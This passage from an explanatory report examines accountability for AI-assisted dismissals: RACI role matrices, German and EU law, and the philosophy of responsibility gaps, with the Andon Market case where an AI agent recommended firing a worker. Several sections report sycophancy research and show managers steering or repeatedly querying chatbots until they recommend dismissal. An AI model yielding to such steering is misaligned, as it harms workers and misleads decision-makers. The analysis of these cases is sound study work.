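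Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* proposes that a business should be able to identify the policy, the records and the human review behind the dismissal. Andon Labs can produce the policy and much of the record. The published accounts show that a human review took place, but not who did it or what they checked.

### A matrix for a mid-sized employer

A firm of about 300 people might use an AI system that analyses attendance and performance and can propose dismissals. It would need to fill six roles in the RACI matrix. The system owner is a named employee who looks after the AI system and can switch it off. The senior approver might be the operations director, and the appeal hearer the managing director. "A/R" means one person both does the task and is accountable for the result.

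| Step | Line manager | HR | Legal adviser | System owner | Senior approver | Appeal hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy | C | A/R | C | C | C | I |
| Running the AI system and checking its data | C | C | C | A/R | I | – |
| Completing the worker's file | R | A | – | C | – | – |
| Fixing the question to the AI | I | A | C | R | – | – |
| Recommending dismissal or an alternative | A/R | I | – | C | – | – |
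| Reviewing the case and hearing the worker | C | A/R | C | C | – | – |
| Deciding | I | C | C | I | A/R | – |
| Telling the worker and giving reasons | I | C | C | – | A/R | – |
| Hearing an appeal | C | C | – | C | C | A/R |

Data collection has two rows in the matrix because it involves two tasks. The system owner can check whether clock-in times reach the AI correctly, but cannot know whether a worker had permission to come in late, which the line manager may have given informally. HR is accountable if a doctor's note is missing from the file, and the system owner is accountable if the clock was wrong.

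The line manager is only Informed (I) about the question put to the AI. She may already want the worker gone, and her own wording could reveal that to the system. The system owner therefore writes one neutral question for all cases, and HR approves it. It is better to ask for the options and the evidence on each side than to ask whether to dismiss.

The line manager makes the recommendation, even though the AI produces one first. She must write it in her own name, say whether a warning would be enough, and defend it if HR asks. HR is marked I (informed) in that row because it reviews the recommendation next, and a reviewer who helped write it would be checking her own work. The worker has no column because the firm assigns her no duties in the dismissal process, but HR must hear her before the review ends, since she is often the only person who knows why she was late.

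For the decision itself, the line manager's role drops to Informed. Her view is already in the file, where the worker can respond to it, but the worker couldn't respond to anything she told the approver privately. The legal adviser is Consulted but never Accountable, because she can estimate the risk of losing in court, but a legally safe dismissal can still be a poor decision. The system owner is Informed of the outcome because a refused recommendation may point to a fault in the system.

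The approver also tells the worker the reasons for the dismissal. Many firms leave this to the line manager, but in this design the line manager did not make the decision and so cannot explain why the firm chose dismissal over a warning.

The approver must not hear the appeal, because she would be judging her own reasons. A worker who says the AI misread the record would have to persuade someone who has already accepted that reading. In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum would be the same person. Acas, Britain's public advisory body on workplace disputes, asks employers in its code on disciplinary procedures to give appeals, wherever possible, to a manager who was not previously involved in the case. The hearer's column is therefore empty from the second row to the eighth. At the hearing the approver is Consulted, which means she explains her decision and answers questions, then leaves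 before the hearer decides. The legal adviser has a dash because she helped with the original decision, so the hearer needs separate advice.

Independence also depends on rank. If the person hearing an appeal reports to the approver, he may hesitate to reverse her decision, whatever the RACI table shows. A firm with nobody above the approver can bring in a non-executive director or an outsider, if it agrees beforehand to accept the result. A very small employer may not manage even that. Dara, who owns the four bakeries, could ask an outside HR adviser to hear appeals, but she could still ignore the advice unless she had bound herself to follow it.

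### Where the AI belongs

None of the six columns is for the AI. Other designs would give it an R or a C, and the difference matters when its recommendation is wrong. Suppose a warehouse moves a packer's starting time from eight o'clock to nine, but nobody updates the AI system. She arrives on time every day, but the system counts twelve late arrivals and recommends dismissal.

Giving the AI an R for drafting is accurate, since it compiled the figures and wrote the text. It also suits firms that run several AI agents like a small staff. Fortune describes operations at Andon Labs in which a lead agent works as a kind of chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. In the packer's case, though, the R does harm because the cell looks full, so the firm may not give the task to a person, and nobody is then responsible for asking the packer about her hours.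 A human assistant might have remembered the change, or could have explained afterwards why they missed it, whereas the system had only the old rota. A firm that prefers this design should put a person in the same row with an explicit duty to check the figures.

Marking the AI as Consulted (C) treats it as an adviser and leaves the decision with people. The manager rightly answers for following its advice. But if the AI counted twelve late arrivals using an outdated rota, nobody answers for the rota, because a Consulted party is not accountable for the result. Consultation also implies an exchange of views, and asking the system again would only return the same twelve late arrivals. Many systems flag workers without being asked, and so select whom the manager will consider, which is more than an adviser normally does.

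This design treats the AI as a tool, leaves it out of the table and lists a named system owner instead. In the packer's case, the system owner answers for the rota, the line manager for recommending dismissal without asking the packer, HR for a review that missed the error, and the approver for relying on that review. This is the best of the three designs because it assigns each mistake to somebody who could have prevented it.

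The RACI matrix has two weaknesses. Someone who reads it a year later may assume that the line manager did the analysis herself, so the matrix should name the AI system in every row where people use its output. The system's owner within the firm may also be unable to inspect it if the firm bought it from a vendor. She can still answer for testing it, monitoring its errors and keeping it in use, while the contract determines who must correct it.

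Luna's column in the Andon Market table is consistent with this because that table reconstructs past events, and most of the work would be missing without Luna. A table of future duties has to name people who can carry them out and answer for them.

### When advice settles the outcome

A Consulted person has no power to decide, but her advice can determine the outcome. A lawyer who warns that the firm will probably lose in court may stop a dismissal that the approver wanted. An adviser can also influence the decision by leaving things out. Luna proposed a final written warning alongside dismissal. If it had mentioned only dismissal, the people at the lab might never have compared the two. Reviewers' tendency to defer to AI advice can increase this influence.

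At Andon Market, people also influenced the AI. When Luna proposed a verbal warning, it added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting", according to the log quoted by Mint. In reply, the staff member reported formal conversations and raised the question of fit. According to Профиль, the staff member also mentioned the employee's constant lateness and said that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the employee's shifts. The staff member was only consulted (C) on the recommendation, but this reply, which Luna had invited, may well have determined it.

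A firm can limit this by recording facts separately from opinions. A reviewer can check a statement such as "Formal conversations took place on these two dates, and here are the notes." "Something goes wrong on every shift" is an opinion, so it belongs in the line manager's own recommendation, where the worker can dispute it. It also helps to count how often the approver disagrees with an adviser. A low figure proves little by itself, because the advice may have been good, so the firm learns more from cases where the advice later turned out to be wrong.

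### When the law requires consultation

The law requires some consultation. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Section 102 of the Works Constitution Act obliges an employer with a works council to consult it before every dismissal and to tell it the grounds. "Dismissal" here means termination by the employer, so an agreed exit does not count. A dismissal without this consultation is void, so the worker still has her job. The council has one week to object to an ordinary dismissal and at most three days to object to a dismissal without notice. If it does not respond to an ordinary dismissal within the week, the law treats its silence as consent.

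The council has no general veto under section 102, so the employer may go ahead over its objection, but some objections have consequences. If the council argues in time that the worker could fill another post in the company, for example, the employer must attach the council's statement to the notice. A worker who then challenges the dismissal in court can usually demand to keep working until the case ends. Marking the council with a C in the matrix understates these effects. It also doesn't show that failing to consult the council makes the dismissal invalid, whereas forgetting a Consulted colleague in an ordinary row is only a lapse. A German version of the table therefore needs a separate row for the hearing, which must take place before the notice goes out, with the approver Accountable.

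German courts expect the employer to describe the facts fully enough for the works council to judge the grounds for dismissal without investigating, so forwarding a score does not satisfy section 102. The courts treat knowingly misleading information as if no hearing had taken place. The employer must also give its actual reasons. If an approver relied mainly on an AI ranking but told the council only about lateness, the dismissal would be at risk.

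Section 95 of the Act also requires the council's consent to guidelines for selecting whom to dismiss, and a 2021 amendment clarified that this applies when AI helps draw them up. In a redundancy, the employer may therefore need the council's agreement to the criteria behind an AI ranking, but only has to hear the council on each resulting dismissal. RACI marks both roles with a C, whereas RAPID separates them into Agree and Input. In Britain, an employer that skips compulsory consultation on collective redundancies may have to pay compensation, but the dismissals still take effect.

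### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, also covers roles, though it doesn't prescribe a RACI matrix. Auditors can certify organisations against it. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. Top management must also assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how well it works. An annex lists controls that an organisation must either adopt or justify leaving out, including defined roles for AI, a process for reporting concerns about it, and a division of responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers.

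The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and makes recommendations, whereas the ISO standard sets requirements. Under the framework, organisations should document roles and lines of communication, and executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Organisations should also distinguish the roles of people and AI when the two work together, and assign the task of overriding or switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The table for the mid-sized employer assigns that task to the system owner.

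The ISO standard names authorities as well as responsibilities, so it covers the mismatch between the two that concerned teachers of management after Fayol. Neither document specifies who should approve a dismissal or hear an appeal. ISO certification applies to the management system, so it does not prove that anyone examined a particular worker's case.

### What a matrix cannot do

A RACI matrix records what a firm intended, which may differ from what its people did. The matrix can sit unread in a shared folder, much as Luna's handbook sat in its notes, while a manager approves dismissals from her phone. If she goes on holiday and the matrix names no deputy, a colleague may log in under her name, and the record will then attribute the decision to someone who never saw the file.

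*Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a guide by Michael Smith and James Erwin, includes the power to say yes or no, and to veto, in its definition of Accountable. Firms also sometimes mark a person as Accountable without granting that power. A director may, for example, need her superior's consent each time she rejects a recommendation.

Lack of time has a similar effect. A director who must approve forty dismissals in a four-hour afternoon has six minutes for each, which may not be enough to read a file, let alone ask the worker anything. Lack of information is harder to notice, because the director may believe she has seen the case when her screen shows only a score, a summary and a button. In the packer's case, twelve late arrivals would look conclusive on such a screen, and she would realize the figure was wrong only if she knew about the change of hours.

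## Accountability gaps

A firm can put a name in every row of its matrix and still find, after a bad dismissal, that nobody suitable can answer for it. Writers call this an accountability gap or a responsibility gap, but both terms cover situations that have little in common. Sometimes many people contributed and none of them did enough to deserve the blame. Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for blame at all. Sometimes the person who should answer can't explain the AI's output, or the wrong person answers. A firm needs to know which of these it faces, because fixing one can cause another. For example, if many people contributed and the firm holds the most junior of them accountable, the wrong person is now answering for the dismissal.

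### Many hands

Suppose an insurer has to cut sixty posts. An analyst exports two years of sales figures, HR decides how much weight to give them, a vendor's software uses them to rank staff, branch managers confirm the figures for their own staff, and a director who sees only the sixty names approves the list. One woman on the list was on maternity leave for seven months of that period, and the software treated them as months without sales. The analyst didn't know what the export was for. HR and the vendor each assumed the other would correct for absences. The woman's branch manager confirmed that her sales figures were correct but didn't check how the software used them.

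The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because she may have had little influence on her subordinates. He also rejected blaming the organisation, or everyone in it, because that ignores the difference between a person who pushed for the decision and one who filed the papers. He preferred to judge each official by what she caused or failed to prevent, and to excuse her only for ignorance or compulsion. He thought officials claim these excuses too easily, and argued that someone who should have expected a certain kind of error is not excused because she did not foresee the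 particular one.

By this standard the analyst has a good excuse, but the insurer's HR staff have a poor one, since anyone who ranks employees on two years of sales should expect some of them to have been on leave. The central failure, though, may be that neither HR nor the vendor emailed one question, and neither omission seems as serious as what happened to the woman.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and listed three other barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody feels obliged to answer for them; people blame the computer; and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures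 in its software, safety design and testing. All four barriers could appear at the insurer. The vendor can call the missing correction a bug and point to a clause in the contract, and the branch manager can say that the system did the ranking. Nissenbaum wanted the profession to agree on a standard of care, so that a bug might count as negligence. She also warned against letting liability replace accountability, because a company can pay compensation without anyone explaining what went wrong.

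Outsiders cannot divide the blame for what happened at Andon Market because the published accounts don't name the people involved. The case resembles one of many hands, since Business2Community points out that the design of the process, the prompts and the human review all shaped the outcome. But the lab is a small company whose staff presumably know who prompted Luna, so it could easily supply the names.

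### Systems that nobody can predict

Many hands can spoil a decision made entirely on paper. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that machines which learn had created a new difficulty. Traditionally the manufacturer or the operator answers for what a machine does. According to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly bear moral responsibility or liability for it. Society must then stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. For a dismissal, the argument would run like this:

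1. A person is to blame for a harmful outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. A learning system takes both control and foresight away from the people who build it and the people who run it.
3. Therefore no one is to blame for the harm it does.

The argument that there is an accountability gap is strongest when no person reviews the case. Suppose a delivery platform trains a model to detect fraud, and the model learns that couriers who change phones mid-shift are often sharing an account. It then closes the account of a courier who changed phones because his had broken. The engineers had tested the model carefully, and nobody had chosen that pattern. The courier has lost his income, but it is hard to identify anyone who did something wrong.

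The argument is much weaker for a recommendation that a person could have refused. The first premise is plausible, but a lot depends on what someone has to foresee. If an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and gets 2% of them wrong, its owner should expect about twenty mistakes. She can't know which workers they will affect, but she can have somebody look for the mistakes.

The second premise treats the recommendation and the dismissal as one act. Perhaps nobody at Andon Labs could predict what Luna would write, but they did not need to, because they read it before it took effect and were free to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. Someone who must approve a recommendation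 has a good deal of opportunity to intervene, but if she has only six minutes per file, she has less opportunity and therefore some excuse. The person who set that limit does not have the same excuse, because no learning system took away their control.

Even if both premises hold for builders and operators, it does not follow that no one is accountable, because a reviewed dismissal also involves a decision-maker. That conclusion would also require that no person reviewed the output before it caused harm, which is true for the courier but not for the employee at Andon Market. The Next Web made a similar distinction when it wrote that the harder version of the liability question "arrives only when nobody stands behind the agent".

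Matthias's claim that society can't realistically give up these machines is also weaker here. Employers can still dismiss people without AI, as they always have, so using it is a choice that someone can be asked to defend.

People can also lose control of a system that does not learn. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* stresses that the automated systems that ended Diallo's job could not learn from data and had no built-in knowledge of human resources. The article even blames the absence of AI for what happened. His managers were helpless because of how someone had linked the systems, and an employer can foresee the effects of such links quite well.

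### An approver who cannot explain the output

Suppose a hospital administrator receives a "conduct risk" score of 87 for a porter, with a recommendation to dismiss him. She finds two minor complaints in his file, trusts the score and ends his contract. When the porter asks what the score means, she doesn't know, and the vendor treats the method as a trade secret. The vendor's engineers could describe how they trained the model but might not be able to explain why this porter scored 87. The administrator clearly made the decision, and many people would blame her for it, but she cannot give the porter the reasons he is owed.

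*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes this problem from blame. It calls Matthias's problem the culpability gap, in which people deserve no blame for what an AI system did. In a moral accountability gap, people don't understand the systems they work with well enough to explain their own conduct to others. A public accountability gap arises when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. The active responsibility gap concerns the future, and arises when the people who design or use a system don't know their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. The administrator is in a moral accountability gap, and also in an active responsibility gap if the hospital never told her what the score leaves out.

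Houston's public school district used scores from a private company's statistical model to evaluate teachers, including in dismissal decisions, and the company kept its method secret. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal court let the teachers' due-process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district later settled. Teachers could easily have identified the officials in charge, but that would not have helped them find errors in their scores.

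Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise three common reactions to these gaps: fatalism, the view that the problem is new and insoluble; deflationism, the view that it is unreal; and "solutionism", the belief that one technical or legal tool will fix it. Relying on a program that listed the factors behind the porter's score of 87 would be an example of solutionism. The list would help the administrator, but it would not give her time to look into the factors or the authority to overrule them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to plan people and machines together for "meaningful human control", so that the combined system responds to the relevant human reasons and fits what people are able to do. For the porter, that might mean dropping the score and sending the administrator the two complaints.

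*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Both terms fit dismissals fairly well. There is an epistemic gap when an administrator has the power to decide but lacks the relevant knowledge. There is a control misalignment when a line manager must sign whatever the software proposes, because she may know the worker and the facts but lacks the control that her signature implies.

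### The nearest person takes the blame

That line manager may be wrongly blamed for the dismissal, which is worse than being unable to explain it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility may wrongly fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises her comparison, the moral version protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This may be accidental or intentional.

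Elish's cases include two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light in the control room went out when a valve received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height lost control. The people made real mistakes in both accidents, but Elish objects that public accounts focused much more on those mistakes than on the design that made them more likely.

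A dismissal could go the same way. In a hypothetical warehouse, a night supervisor receives dismissal recommendations on a handheld device whose only button is "Confirm". He can send doubts to an email address that nobody reads. When a court finds one of the dismissals unfair, the company announces that a supervisor failed to check the record, and demotes him. He did fail to check it, but he had no way to refuse the recommendation, and the screen misled him much as the light misled the operators. The "twelve late arrivals" it showed may have been only twelve clock-in times that did not match an old rota.

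Whether someone has been unfairly blamed for an AI system's failure depends on how much he could have changed. The staff member who asked Luna about "the right fit" could have asked something else, and nothing suggests that the lab would have punished a refusal, so it is reasonable to blame him for that question. A better example of someone at risk of unfair blame is a shop employee at Andon Market, in an incident unrelated to the dismissal. The Next Web reports that two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee could not accept cash, a card or any other payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors seem to have drawn conclusions about the system rather than the employee, but other customers might have unfairly blamed the employee, who was the only person there to blame.

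Elish studied a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, which is a good way to find a pattern but not to measure it. Measuring how readily people blame a reviewer who followed an AI requires experiments.

### The case against the gap

Several philosophers think the alarm about responsibility gaps is mistaken. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich considers what may be the hardest case, weapons that select their own targets. He rejects the usual assumption that a commander has no control over whether such a weapon causes unjustified harm, and argues more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the practice of holding people responsible is more varied and adaptable than Matthias allowed. For instance, where blame seems out of place, it can still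 make sense to demand reasons or insist that somebody do better.

There is a strong case that a manager who dismisses staff on the advice of an AI system she can't predict is still accountable. If she drew the names from a hat, she could neither control nor foresee the result, but nobody would accept that as an excuse, because she chose to use the hat and then to act on the name she drew. She makes the same two choices when she adopts the AI system and follows its advice. An AI may be far better than a hat, but that is a reason for thinking her choice was a good one, and she can be asked to give it. Even Petersson, who warned that developers are training models to be "more ruthless", put the choice with people: "If we allow them to fire people", he said, according to The Star.

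The gap may not be new either. Managers have always depended on references, informants and junior staff whose errors they could not foresee, and Thompson was writing about civil servants. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that debate about responsibility gaps in medicine reveals obligations that health professionals had before AI tools and would still have without them. Personnel managers likewise owed workers a fair hearing long before AI tools existed.

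In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when they occur and why they would be bad. The second question is difficult for anyone who thinks mainly about blame. If everyone behaved well and a dismissal still went wrong, the worker needs her job back or compensation, and the law can often make an employer provide either without finding an individual at fault.

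These arguments resolve most cases in which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. Even the courier's platform chose to close accounts overnight without human review, and it could have foreseen that some couriers would be innocent. A few cases remain, such as when an approver reads everything, hears the worker and still relies on a forged timesheet that no reasonable check would have exposed. She is blameless, as a manager deceived by a lying witness would be, so the use of AI raises no new problem here.

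The problem of many hands, where responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to an outcome, remains, though in a weaker form. Blaming whoever chose to deploy the system is a good answer when one person made that choice, but it helps less when a committee bought the product, the vendor set its thresholds and the director who signed the contract has since left.

The sceptics' arguments leave the problem of unexplained output almost entirely unsolved. They may well prove that the hospital administrator is to blame, but the porter will still not know what the system's output of 87 means. Tigard can say that the porter is entitled to ask the administrator for reasons, but she has none to give. The hospital must therefore change the information she receives before she decides.

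Misplaced blame also remains a problem, and a careless version of the sceptics' argument makes it worse. If following the system is enough to make someone responsible, the night supervisor is responsible because he pressed the button. By Himmelreich's argument, responsibility lies higher in the hierarchy, with whoever gave the supervisor a device with only one button.

For whatever blameless harm remains, Nyholm and Lang, writing about "black box" AI in health care, want the people involved to voluntarily take on some moral responsibility, even for things that are not strictly their fault. An HR director could do this by telling workers, before any are dismissed, that she will answer for every AI recommendation the firm follows. Many good managers already talk this way about their teams. But a volunteer can change her mind when a case becomes expensive, so workers are safer if the duty is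 written into the director's job.

### Choosing whom to blame

Montgomery argued in 2026 that an institution can blame either the system or the reviewer, as suits it. When a person approves an AI recommendation, the firm has two accounts of the same dismissal. It can tell a worker who suspects her manager bore a grudge that an impartial system assessed her record, and tell a regulator who asks about automated dismissals that a person always makes the final choice. Both answers may be accurate as far as they go, and neither the worker nor the regulator is likely to hear what the other was told. The firm can also wait to choose an account until it knows what went wrong. It can call a bad recommendation a technical fault, or call it human error if someone approved a sensible recommendation for the wrong worker. In both cases, no one asks who decided to combine the system with the reviewer.

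Andon Labs said in a post on X that its AI, Luna, "decided" to part with the employee, while its chief executive, Petersson, explained why the people at the lab had not intervened. The Indian Express reports that the shop's starting balance of $100,000 had fallen to $61,186 after five months, and that Petersson thought Claude's business decisions and management had contributed. They may have, but the lab chose the model and let it run the shop. Still, this is not good evidence of deliberate blame-shifting. The lab said in its announcement that it had to remind Luna to act, and a company that wanted to shift blame to its AI would have kept quiet about that.

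*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that an algorithm's decisions can be easier to investigate than a person's. It is hard to prove why a manager rejected someone, because she may lie about her reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, somebody had to choose what it should predict and which data it should learn from, and an investigator can examine those choices. She can also change one fact about a person and see whether the result changes. In the insurer's redundancies, she could remove the seven months of leave from the calculation and run the ranking again. She could not run that test if sixty branch managers had discussed their staff informally instead.

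This is a serious point in favour of AI recommendations. It also applies to language models, though they are harder to investigate. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the investigator has to run it many times. She also needs the version the firm used, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

But Kleinberg and his colleagues said this benefit depends on a rule requiring firms to keep the data and let outsiders examine it. Without such a rule, the firm holds all the evidence and can release only the parts that suit it, so Montgomery's problem remains. The audit also covers only the machine's share of the work. An investigator could estimate how much the staff member's last message mattered by replaying Luna's task with and without it. She could not replay the offline conversations with the employee, and without notes she would have to rely on someone's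 account of what was said.

It is convenient for a firm to be able to explain a dismissal one way to the worker and another way to the regulator. A firm willing to give that up can record who decided, and on what grounds, on the day of the dismissal. It then has to give both the same answer.

### Asking until the AI agrees

Sometimes a person uses an AI recommendation to avoid blame for their own decision. For example, a hotel manager who wants to dismiss a receptionist asks a chatbot how to handle three guest complaints about him. It suggests talking to him. She adds that he is "poisoning the team" and asks again, and it suggests a written warning. She then tells it to assume that warnings have failed, though she has never given one, and asks for the strongest course a responsible employer could take. The chatbot now recommends dismissal. She forwards only that last answer to head office,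 with a note saying that she also consulted the AI.

A manager who already wants to dismiss someone can easily get a chatbot to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. Newer models may do this less.

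A manager may be able to get a recommendation to dismiss someone without changing her wording, by repeating the question and keeping only the answer she likes. In the Andon Labs replay, the older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. If each attempt is independent and has that chance, the probability of at least one such recommendation in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten.

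She is accountable for the recommendation, since the chatbot did little more than draft her letter. The excuses Matthias offered to operators do not apply to her. She could not predict any single answer, but she decided which one would count, and she knew what it would be because she was waiting for it. She is also accountable for the false statement about earlier warnings. In the matrix for the mid-sized employer, she would have the A for recommending.

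A manager sometimes has good reason to ask the AI again. If her first request left out a doctor's note, she should add it and repeat the question. A follow-up is fair if it adds true, relevant information that she would have sent whatever the first answer was, but she is steering the AI if her follow-up tells it what to recommend.

At Andon Market, a single message both reported offline conversations about the employee's lateness, which were relevant if they took place, and hinted at the result. Pirate Wires quotes the company as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach the point of making a decision. That describes the reminder about the handbook well enough, but not the later message, because Luna had already proposed a formal warning by then. Petersson's phrase, "a leading question", describes that message better. The staff member did not press Luna repeatedly, and the case is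 much milder than the hotel manager's, but whoever wrote the message is accountable for at least part of the move from a warning to dismissal.

The approver at head office is in a harder position because the hotel manager has deceived her. She is still responsible for the decision to dismiss, but how far others can blame her depends on whether she could have asked for the manager's whole exchange with the AI. Many firms would have no copy to show her. A firm that lets managers consult private chatbot accounts about their staff, and keeps no copies, is accountable for the missing record. Without that record, the approver thinks the manager and the AI assessed the receptionist separately and agreed, when the AI's recommendation only repeats the manager's view.

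## What makes a dismissal a human decision: the legal tests

A court may not accept that an approver decided a dismissal just because she signed it after reading one forwarded AI answer. If no person really decided the dismissal, some laws give the worker extra rights and others forbid it. These laws word the requirement for human involvement differently, so an employer can pass one test and fail another.

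### A conclusion in somebody's mind

The simplest test is whether anyone made up their mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Federal Court of Australia applied it to a letter from the tax office. Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 of interest, which his accountant had asked the tax office to cancel. An officer discussed a lump-sum payment with him and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it to borrow from his bank and paid on time, but the tax office later agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

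Pintarich lost, although the majority accepted that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel so much. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that Pintarich failed to get a further appeal to the High Court, and that the tax office takes the ruling to confirm that both elements are necessary.

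Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought such an official should not be able to disown the letter. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated, because Australian agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He still thought authority mattered, and gave the example of a tax demand issued by a dog catcher, which people could safely ignore.

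The case concerned a public official's power under a tax statute, so it does not govern dismissals by private employers, and the majority accepted that their general description of a decision may not suit every issue. But when a computer sends a dismissal notice, it is easy to confuse whether a person decided with whether the employer is bound by what it sent, and the judges' disagreement separates these questions. Suppose a payroll system emails a dismissal notice by mistake. On the majority's reasoning nobody has decided anything, which helps a worker who wants to keep her job. The employer could use the same reasoning to disown an automatic letter that promised to keep her on. The majority's approach is the better guide to whether a person decided, but Kerr's is fairer on what binds the employer.

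The majority's test is also easy to pass. A letter that nobody read fails the test, but a supervisor who glances at a recommendation and presses "Confirm" has arguably reached a conclusion, if only that the software is probably right. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that the trial judge described the mental part more fully, as deliberation, assessment or analysis by the authorised officer. Data protection law is closer to the trial judge's version.

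### One word in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job is such an effect. The article allows these decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. An employer can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers are free to refuse it. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the worker can put her case, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

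Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, revised in 2018, say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture for a decision not to count as "solely" automated under Article 22. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the article by having someone approve the AI's recommendation with one click. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have reasoned in much the same way.

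In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because specialist staff reviewed the signals from its software. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human part was much more than a symbolic act. Uber needed to show what its staff had contributed, and a general description of a review team was not enough. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software was wrong about the drivers.

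The Australian tax office won by arguing that no person had made the decision, while Uber tried to win by arguing that people had. An employer will naturally describe the same click in whichever way helps its case, so the test has to depend on what the person did. Article 22 gives employers a reason to overstate the human review, because if a person was meaningfully involved, the article no longer applies and the worker loses the rights it grants to human intervention and to contest the result. The worker then has to cast doubt on a review they did not see.

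### A score that already settles the matter

A person can have full authority over a decision and still let a score determine it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a bank a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank refused her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the lending decision.

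The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. The bank did not know the method, and SCHUFA, which did, would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing. The hospital porter with a "conduct risk" score of 87 is in the same position. On this reasoning, if the hospital draws strongly on the vendor's scores when it ends contracts, the vendor may have made the decision for the purposes of Article 22 before the administrator opens the porter's file.

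It is less clear how far the ruling applies to employment. The judges were worried about a split between two organisations, which does not exist when an employer runs its own scoring system. They also did not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had pointed out that a bad score led to refusal in almost all cases, which suggests measuring how often the decision follows the score. But managers may have good reasons to follow a good system often. A better measure is what they decide when the score conflicts with the rest of the file. If the hospital dismisses porters who, like this one, have a high score and a clean record, the score determines the outcome.

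### What the person must know and be able to do

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement ...". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance or behaviour. Because the involvement must be "in the taking of the decision", a manager who looks at the case only after the worker complains is providing a safeguard and did not take part in the original decision.

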